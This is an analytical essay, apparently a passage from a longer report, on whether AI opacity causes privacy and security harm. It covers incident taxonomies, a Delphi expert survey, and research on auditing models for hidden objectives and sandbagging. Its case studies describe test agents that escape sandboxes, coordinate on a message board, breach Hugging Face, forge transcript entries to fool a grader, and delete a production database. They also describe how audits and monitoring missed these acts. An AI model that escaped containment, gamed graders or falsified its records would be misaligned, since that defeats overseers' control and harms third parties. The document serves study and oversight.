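| Part of the chain | Category | What the definition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity and unmanageability | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Difficulty in understanding or explaining a system's decisions, which can lead to mistrust, weak accountability and an inability to find and correct errors |
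| Unpredictability | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions |
| Privacy harm | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Systems that memorise and leak personal data, or infer private facts without consent |
| Security harm | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Weaknesses in systems, development tools and hardware that somebody can exploit |

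The definition of category 7.4 runs from not understanding a system to not being able to correct it, but stops before any leak or attack. A case that ended in a leak fits more obviously in category 2.1. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used the same categories to survey experts, notes that each entry in the repository went into the single most relevant category. When each case gets only one label, a chain of events is usually classified by its last step, because that is the part somebody noticed and reported.

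The repository also classifies risks by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. But each question takes only one answer. If a chatbot leaks an old support ticket, a coder could answer "human, unintentional, before deployment" for the decision to train on tickets, or "AI, unintentional, after deployment" for the reply that revealed the ticket. Both answers are correct, but the form has no place to record that the decision led to the reply. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together. They used "other" for 21% of the coded risks, where the cause was an interaction or the original list left it unclear.

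The label can also be too broad. "Lack of transparency" might describe a company that keeps a model secret even though its engineers understand it. The OECD's monitor has a similar problem. It tags each event with the OECD principles for AI that the event calls into question, including "transparency and explainability". Under that principle, companies should also tell people when they are dealing with a machine, so a chatbot that posed as a human could get the tag even if it ran on a readable script.

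### One incident, coded two ways

Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT, which had told him that he had murdered two of his sons, shows how much depends on the method. A coder who may choose only one label would probably pick "false or misleading information". The incident would then add one to the count for misinformation and nothing to the counts for privacy or opacity. A coder who records every link might write this:

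| Link in the chain | Category | Role of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT invents a murder conviction | 3.1 False or misleading information | None established |
| The story includes his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | None established |
| Nobody can confirm from the model that the tendency to tell the story has gone | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Makes the fault harder to correct |

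The same incident now counts once in each category, but it counts under privacy only because of the true details. MIT's definition covers private facts that a system leaks or infers correctly, so it excludes the invented conviction, even though a complaint under privacy law was entirely about that conviction. Coders could also disagree about the third row. ChatGPT stopped producing the story once it could search the web, and a coder who thought this resolved the problem would leave the row out.

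Suppose, with invented figures, that a database holds 1,000 incidents and opacity contributed to 300 of them. If coders give each incident only one label, they might file ten of the 300 under 7.4, because the others involved a leak, an injury or a false story that was easier to see. They might also file 15 cases of ordinary corporate secrecy there. The published count would be 25, a twelfth of the true number, and 15 of those cases would have nothing to do with unreadable models.

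Recording every link would correct this but could easily overcount opacity. Nearly every neural network incident involves a model that nobody could fully interpret, so a careless coder could add 7.4 to all of them, even a leak caused by ordinary software mixing up two sessions. To avoid this, the coder has to judge whether the harm would have been smaller if the engineers had understood the model, and newspaper articles seldom contain enough information to tell. Goals, Methods and Failures, a labelling scheme for the AI Incident Database, lets coders mark a technical cause as known or merely possible. This makes the uncertainty explicit, but a great many causes end up marked only as possible.

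Comparing the opacity label with the privacy and security labels is also unreliable for another reason. European law requires companies to report many personal data breaches to a regulator, and victims of a leak often find out for themselves. Nothing comparable forces a company to announce that its engineers couldn't work out why a model misbehaved. The records would therefore contain more privacy incidents than opacity incidents even if opacity had contributed to every privacy incident.

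### Mechanisms of harm and developers' warnings

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts incidents into six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: a system harms people by design, somebody misuses it, or somebody attacks it. In the other three, the AI fails, its human overseers fail, or an organisation introduces a working system into a setting where it does damage.

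Opacity isn't one of the six mechanisms, and this seems right, because an unreadable model doesn't hurt anyone until something else happens. It can still contribute to several of them, for example by hiding a backdoor or by leaving a supervisor unable to tell a sound recommendation from a bad one. A regulator could learn from a count by mechanism how many harms came from attacks or poor oversight, but not how many would have been prevented if the model had been readable.

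Developers' own warnings are a third kind of record. The *AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) collected about 3,000 risk mentions from nearly 460,000 model cards, the notes developers publish with their models, and compared them with the MIT repository and the AI Incident Database. Developers focused on technical problems such as bias, while researchers wrote more about effects on society. Neither group paid much attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among recorded incidents.

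That mismatch is a good reason not to measure harm by the length of a risk list. Model cards have another weakness when it comes to opacity, because developers can warn only of faults they know about. They could truthfully write on almost any card that nobody fully understands the model, but this would not help a user choose between two models.

### The Delphi study

In a study published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge the risks directly. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. They held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

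Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about. 163 of them (60%) claimed expertise in transparency and interpretability, more than in any other risk, compared with 106 for privacy and 103 for security vulnerabilities. The larger number of raters makes the transparency rating less sensitive to a few unusual answers, but it reflects who joined the panel and is not evidence that the risk is serious.

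For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might result over the next five years. The levels ran from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), and the study turned each answer into an average. An expert who gave the five levels 5%, 15%, 40%, 30% and 10% would have a mean severity of

0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.25.

The definitions, which MIT FutureTech reproduces with its chart of the results, focus on very large-scale harm. A breach of identifiable data is minor if it affects up to 1,000 people, so a chatbot that revealed a few hundred customers' addresses would count as minor. A breach that affects up to a million people is substantial. A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as a global loss of privacy.

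The panel gave its five highest severity scores, between 3.44 and 3.49, to dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Privacy, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency were outside the top five, so each scored no more than 3.44. Participants also estimated the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures, putting it at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five. Privacy, security and transparency were again outside the five, so the panel's average for each was between 5% and 10%.

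Even 5% is a surprisingly high figure for a lack of transparency. Taken literally, it means at least a one-in-twenty chance that people's inability to understand AI systems will lead to something on the scale of a million deaths by 2030, even with sensible precautions. One possible explanation is that the panel was too pessimistic about everything. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, that worried people may be more likely to join such a panel, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Only about a fifth of the experts they approached through direct invitations and colleagues' nominations took part.

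The other explanation is that participants meant different things by harm "from" a lack of transparency. One, who named it among their top three concerns, wrote that poor interpretability "makes us extremely vulnerable to a broader range of risks", because people can't tell whether an opaque model is lying, or whether it reaches correct answers for bad reasons that will fail on unfamiliar inputs. Another thought that a lack of transparency had no meaningful effect on society in itself. This expert believed that other risks on the list already captured its consequences, and that it deserved a low rating, but not zero, because it contributed to those risks.

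These two experts could agree completely about what will happen but count it under different categories. If half the panel counted later harms and put the probability of catastrophe at 14%, and the other half excluded them and put it at 2%, the average would be 8%, which neither half believes. The questionnaire didn't specify which way to count, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories overlap or interact, although the list treated them as separate. Their figures carefully summarize opinion, but nobody can convert them into the share of leaks or attacks that opacity causes.

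Participants also raised opacity in their written comments on other risks. One, commenting on discrimination, objected to blaming developers because nobody can trace a biased output to a particular choice of data or training. Another wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge as developers scale up AI systems, which makes those capabilities hard to predict and control. A third listed interpretability among the measures that would make unreliable systems more dependable. The study prints only three to five selected comments for each risk, so counting them would be misleading, but they suggest that the rating for category 7.4 leaves out some of what experts believe about opacity.

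Some comments are weak evidence even as opinion. One participant wrote that black boxes had already caused deaths and cited crashes of Boeing aircraft. If this refers to the two 737 MAX crashes, the software involved followed rules that engineers had written. Many pilots didn't know about the software before the first crash because Boeing had left it out of their manuals, which is secrecy rather than the opacity of a neural network.

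A survey could better isolate opacity's contribution by asking participants to estimate the same harm twice, once for today's models and once for models that engineers could read. Saeri and colleagues made a similar comparison for precautions in general, and the panel's estimated probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% with precautions. But they asked about a package of unspecified measures, so the difference doesn't show how much of the improvement, if any, the participants expected from interpretability.

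## What do investigations of real failures show?

An investigator with a company's logs can try to work out how much of the harm from a single failure would have remained if engineers had been able to read the model. She asks whether the harm would still have occurred, lasted as long or spread as far. The experts in the Delphi study never had to estimate how much harm would remain if models were readable.

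A readable account of a model's weights can prevent harm only if someone reads it in time and acts on it. The staff would probably have given such an account about as much attention as they gave the warnings they actually received.

She should also ask whether some other change, such as closing a network connection, would have prevented the harm without making the model less opaque. Nobody can rerun a real failure, so the answers to both questions are judgements, and some are unreliable.

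### A framework for agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of such failures into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. It adapts the approach from fields like aviation, where accident investigators trace a pilot's mistake to the conditions and management decisions behind it.

System factors are features of an agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training data, training method, system prompt and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors change from one use to the next. They include the task, the available tools and the information the agent comes across. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

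If a prompt injection gets the support chatbot to email out a customer's record, the missing filter for such instructions is a system factor and the stranger's message is a contextual one. The chatbot makes a cognitive error when it treats the message as a command. The framework is useful because each category suggests a different repair, and the company may need only one.

Opacity limits what an investigator can find out about these factors, though it is not one of them. An investigator can read an attacker's message but cannot tell from the weights why the model obeyed it. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep complete logs of an agent's inputs and outputs, records of every change to the model, and details of its tools. In serious cases, they also want investigators to have enough access to rerun the model. Without such material, they could not tell whether Copilot had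 failed to recognise the hidden instructions in EchoLeak or had recognised them and complied anyway.

The logs should include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Investigators can read this even when they cannot interpret the model's weights. But Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

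### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a test in which each task requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. One model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use, but OpenAI ran it here without its usual safeguards against hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct connection to the internet.

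The agents being tested got out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They left one another messages on it and used its flaws to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. By OpenAI's account, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, a service in everyday use, and downloaded four private code repositories. The intrusion did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

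OpenAI had long known that models look for unintended ways to score well, a habit known as reward hacking. It had not foreseen that agents it had meant to keep apart would organise themselves. They had started in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. OpenAI then had several chances to notice:

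| Date (2026) | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
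| 5 July | After the package service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected its agents with the intrusion |

The intrusion took place between the last two dates. Hugging Face discovered it independently and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and 55 days after its staff had first seen the message board in use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.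 OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Opacity explains little of the delay in June, because responders had the important facts but misjudged them. By 27 June, they knew that agents were passing messages through the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, even after 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the communication between agents meant.

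The events after the rebuild fit the opacity argument better. OpenAI wiped the message board and closed the known routes, but within two days agents had found another way out and set up a new board. The research model had trained for weeks while agents had the old board and internet access, and whatever it learned then was still in its weights. If the engineers could have read this in the weights, they might have kept the tests closed. They might also have found it by reading what the agents wrote during training, as OpenAI eventually did.

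### What the agents' written reasoning revealed

OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on an analysis of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. The researchers counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

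The agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. In late July Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hardly needed answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate a valid flag for any task. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated grader would check how they obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

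It would have been very hard to infer the agents' aim from their actions alone, because an agent looking for the answers and an agent trying to understand the grader would go through much the same files. The difference matters for prevention, because a company worried only about its answer keys might secure them without addressing the agents' actual aim. OpenAI's own report, published the same day as the outside investigation, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

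The transcripts also showed that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, partly because they tended to help one another. Of 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%) contained false entries that made it look as if an agent had run one command when it had run another. The researchers found only small, obvious trials of this but could not rule out subtler ones. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which is partly why the investigation revealed as much as it did. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents lacked this interest.

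The investigators also had to rely on an opaque model. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed a lie. They also could not question the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

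The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should cover this and examine whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR accepts that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of written reasoning and actions, and it says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by reading text it already had, even though nobody could read the weights. But OpenAI was assessing its own remedy and by then knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that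 a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the ExploitGym run of 27 June would probably have stopped.

### The causes that OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, a model that kept working for a very long time, and messages that diverted other agents from their goals. The evidence about the tasks is striking. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, turned these figures into a ratio. If agents discussed D tasks in all, they discussed 0.93D of the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07D of the other 700. An unsolved task was therefore more likely to come up by a factor of

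(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

The unknown D cancels out. The calculation assumes both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. It also counts tasks rather than agents, so it doesn't mean that an agent with an impossible task was 47 times as likely to misbehave. Unsolved tasks also keep agents busy for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more joined the board more often. Still, the gap is so wide that it is hard to believe the tasks were incidental.

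OpenAI also traces the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness and used it to access and copy the original. The training process rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as the run went on.

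In Ezell and colleagues' terms, these rewards are a system factor, and the impossible tasks and the weaknesses in the package service are contextual factors. The mistaken belief about the grader is a cognitive error, and investigators know about it only because the agents wrote it down.

OpenAI also reported that, in preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt of a commercial product. These changes do not make the weights any easier to read. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests suggest, and "could fall" may describe the best result rather than the typical one.

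If the model's workings had been readable, and somebody had been reading them, the intrusion would probably have ended sooner and might not have happened. But a properly sealed sandbox would also have prevented it, and stopping the run on 27 June might have as well. Opacity hid a habit the model had learned in training, and this made OpenAI's first repair less effective than it seemed. The evidence for the other causes is much more direct than the evidence for opacity.

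### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Bouke's summary covers three incidents, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model. All three happened in misconfigured tests that were connected to the internet. In the first two, the exercise's target also matched a real system. The research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the computer it had broken into was unrelated to its task, but the other two models carried on.

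If Anthropic's engineers could have read Opus 4.7's workings, they might have foreseen that it would continue against a real target, but a sealed test environment would have made that foresight unnecessary. The test set-up was more clearly at fault in another case, which Anthropic disclosed in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 rightly tried to abort its task, but a fault in the software around it prevented it from stopping, and it tried to give up seven more times.

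The Medicare portal case is much less clear. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent under evaluation reached a statistics portal belonging to the Australian government. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, 54 days later, and the public learned of it on 24 September. Bouke attributes the incident to open network access, exposed or shared credentials, and permissions on a live system. He could not establish whether the agent's task was possible or whether the agent tried to stop. He also cites a news report about growing doubts that the agent had "hacked" the portal. The delay shows that OpenAI's monitoring missed the event, but it doesn't show that the model's opacity was the reason, since a record of outgoing connections could have revealed the event without any insight into the model.

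### Open network access in 19 of 22 records

Bouke's audit covers 22 incidents disclosed between January 2025 and late September 2026 in which an AI agent went, or tried to go, beyond what its operators had approved. To separate the agent's part from that of its surroundings, he writes the chance that an agent exceeds its limits on a given attempt as

e = a × b,

where a is the chance that it tries something out of bounds and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In one experiment he cites, a model tried a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so b was about one half. Halving either number halves the danger. Opacity mostly affects what people know about a, because they cannot read from the weights how often an agent will try. If b is zero, they do not need to know.

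In 19 of the 22 incidents, Bouke found open network access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, alone or with another weakness such as an exposed password. This is the best evidence so far that configuration was a common cause. Engineers can check a network connection without understanding the model that uses it, and could presumably have closed most of these connections.

The figure is less reliable than it looks, though, because the 19 rests on one person's reading. A second person recoded parts of the audit without seeing Bouke's answers, but not the part about how the environment let the agent through. Bouke also counts the Hugging Face intrusion as open access, although OpenAI reports that the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which is a different failure from leaving access open. With agents this capable, b no longer depends only on how carefully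 people set up the environment, and Bouke cautions that the two numbers are not independent.

The sample is also one-sided, because companies usually write reports when something gets out and seldom when a barrier stops it. Most of the reports describe an open connection, but this doesn't show how many other test environments had open connections and no incident, or how often the agents tried to get out and failed. To find that out, companies would have to publish their blocked attempts.

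Only one of the 22 incidents happened in deployment. The rest occurred in evaluations, internal tests or training. In the deployed case, from July 2025, an agent deleted a company's production database. Bouke found no open network access in that case, but the agent had permission to change a live system. The audit therefore provides good evidence about how AI developers run their tests, but very little about the products that most people use.

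Companies can also reduce cheating without understanding the model. Bouke describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 54% of the time. When the researchers let it flag a task for a human instead, it cheated 9% of the time. Only one of the 22 incident reports shows whether the agent had any way to stop, the one about the version of Claude that could not get its abort command to work.

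### SyRI and the right to private life

The clearest legal finding linking a lack of transparency to privacy harm concerns SyRI, a Dutch system that may not have been opaque to its operators. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") let authorities combine personal data from different public bodies to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The law permitted 17 categories of data, including people's work, housing, debts and benefits. A risk model picked out people who seemed worth investigating. Civil-rights groups sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

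The court accepted that the state has a legitimate interest in fighting fraud and may use new technology to do so. It then examined whether the law struck a fair balance between that interest and the intrusion into people's lives. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It assured the court that SyRI was simpler than the claimants feared, but gave the judges no objective information to check this. The law also did not oblige the authorities to tell people that SyRI had produced a risk report about them, so someone could come under suspicion without knowing it and be unable to contest the data or the reasoning. The authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and the secrecy made it impossible to verify that the model did not discriminate.

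The judges also objected that the law allowed the authorities to process a very large amount of data with too few safeguards, and that no independent body had to approve a project beforehand. The government did not appeal, and the use of SyRI ended.

In Müller's terms this was shallow opacity, because the model was hidden from the people affected but not from the institution. The court would have had the same complaint about a short list of rules that any official could follow, if the state had kept the list secret. Publishing the list would have removed one of the main grounds for the ruling, though the objections to the quantity of data would have remained. SyRI therefore supports the claim that withholding an explanation can itself contribute to a violation of privacy. It is poor evidence about neural networks, because nobody showed that the officials were unable to understand their own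 model. The ruling is still relevant to neural networks, since a state that used one for the same purpose could not solve the problem by publishing it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Secrecy can also hide a model that doesn't work well. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis warning program from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic had developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Little information about its performance was public, and no independent researchers had published a test of it.

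In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the program's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. With the alarm threshold they used, which lay within the range Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
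| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The program missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, the group for whom a warning would have been most useful. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

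Epic objected that hospitals have to adjust the program to their own patients before using it, and that the study had not allowed for this. Part of the gap may also come from different definitions of when sepsis begins. In October 2022 the medical news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the program. Epic now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data, had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and had made the program rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. The last change corrected a weakness, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The 2021 figures therefore describe only the original version.

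The program was a form of logistic regression, a simple kind of model that a specialist can read, but Epic was unwilling to publish it. If Epic had done so, somebody might have noticed the antibiotic orders years earlier. Still, a hospital could not have worked out from the weights how many of its own patients the program would miss. Wong and colleagues found that out by black-box testing, comparing the program's warnings with the patients' records.

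They measured accuracy, not injuries. A doctor may still have noticed a patient the program missed, and nobody has established how many people, if any, were harmed because a hospital relied on it.

### The cases compared

| Case | Harm | Stated cause | Role of opacity | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 (models under test) | Agents broke into production systems and took private code | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, weak isolation | Hid a habit learned in training and weakened the first repair, but staff also misjudged plain warnings | Good for the events, from detailed logs and a partly independent inquiry; moderate for opacity's role, which rests partly on OpenAI's untested claim |
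| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 (models under test) | Models reached real companies' systems | Misconfigured tests with internet access | None established | Moderate, mainly from the developer's own account |
| Medicare portal, 2026 (model under test) | An agent reached a government portal, with the seriousness in dispute | Open network access, credentials and permissions | Unknown | Weak |
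| SyRI, ruling of 2020 (deployed) | Violation of the right to private life | Secret risk model, too much data, too few safeguards | Secrecy was a ground for the ruling; no proof that officials could not read the model | Strong for secrecy, weak for unreadable models |
| Epic sepsis model, tested in 2021 (deployed) | Missed cases and false alarms, with no count of injuries | Poor accuracy on new patients; Epic blamed a lack of local adjustment | Secrecy probably delayed outside scrutiny of a readable kind of model | Strong for accuracy, weak for harm to patients |

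## Does making models easier to interpret reduce the harm?

To test whether opacity hides faults, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask other people to find it, giving only some of them tools for looking inside. If opacity does hide faults, the people with the tools should find more of them. A more direct test would rerun the Hugging Face intrusion with a model that OpenAI's engineers knew how to interpret, but nobody could do that.

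### Teams looking for a planted fault

The best-known experiment of this kind is the "auditing game" in Samuel Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would, and reward models make mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about such mistakes, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these mistakes and trained it not to disclose this. The model also exploited mistakes that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, as if it had a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

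Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

The successful teams had the training data as well as white-box access, so their success may not be due to white-box access. The training data was a big advantage because it contained documents describing the fault, which a person can read without understanding the model's weights. Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the restricted team.

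*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem. A sandbagging model scores below its real ability on a test, which matters if developers use the test to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not but had distracting habits. A blue team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using prompts, transcripts and linear probes. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three non-sandbagging models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from a coin toss for each model.

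The probes did better than the transcripts. They correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, and the blue team could not easily tell when to trust them. Further training worked best, and a single worked example of a correct answer was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so it did not reliably identify the ones that were, but a developer who only wants a model's true score does not need to identify them. As with Chen and colleagues' automated repairs, the fault was easier to remove than to diagnose. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging planted in this way may be easier to undo than sandbagging that emerges on its own.

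### Repeating the search with agents

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent that could start afresh each time, because people who have played an auditing game once know the answer. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

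| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Automated user messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent to use. Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. The user-message tool gets the model to write what a user might say next. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's reply. These tools count as black-box because they don't use the model's activations, but they require more access than most customers have. A customer using a normal chat window usually can't remove the chat format or write the start of the model's reply.

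Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it generates text, here one that researchers associate with honest statements. Steering lowered the success rate partly because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then pursued.

The other white-box tools helped with only some models. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with none. White-box tools rarely succeeded where other tools failed. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from one to eight in 16 attempts, but automated prefilling achieved 15.

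The agent was partly at fault. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better investigator might learn more from the same readings.

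### When the model explains itself

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when inspecting a model's internals reveals more than asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule about ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third to give no reason, and a third to give a confident but false one. An auditing program was given ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

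Asking the models for their reasons worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the reasons they gave were true. When they gave false reasons or none, gradient-based attribution, which measures how strongly each part of the input affects the answer, improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which translates a model's intermediate activations into words) gave no reliable benefit.

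Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the reason the model gives, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the amount that W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the tool only repeats what the model would have said anyway, I is zero and so is the gain, however impressive the output looks. Any test of interpretability that leaves out the simple step of asking the model will therefore tend to flatter the tools.

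The gain of three to five points may be small partly because of the test models. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the Pando models that gave no reasons and found that training had damaged their general abilities. The models scored about 86% as well as the original model in ordinary conversation. Wang, Bau and Wallace then retrained them on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities improved most. This is only a correlation, and in some of their other experiments less damaged models revealed less. Still, it is a good reason not to treat any single figure for a tool's usefulness as settled.

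Some of their own medical test models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent examined 163 of these models. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. A developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model can't tell whether a tool will help or hinder the audit.

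### Faults that nobody planted

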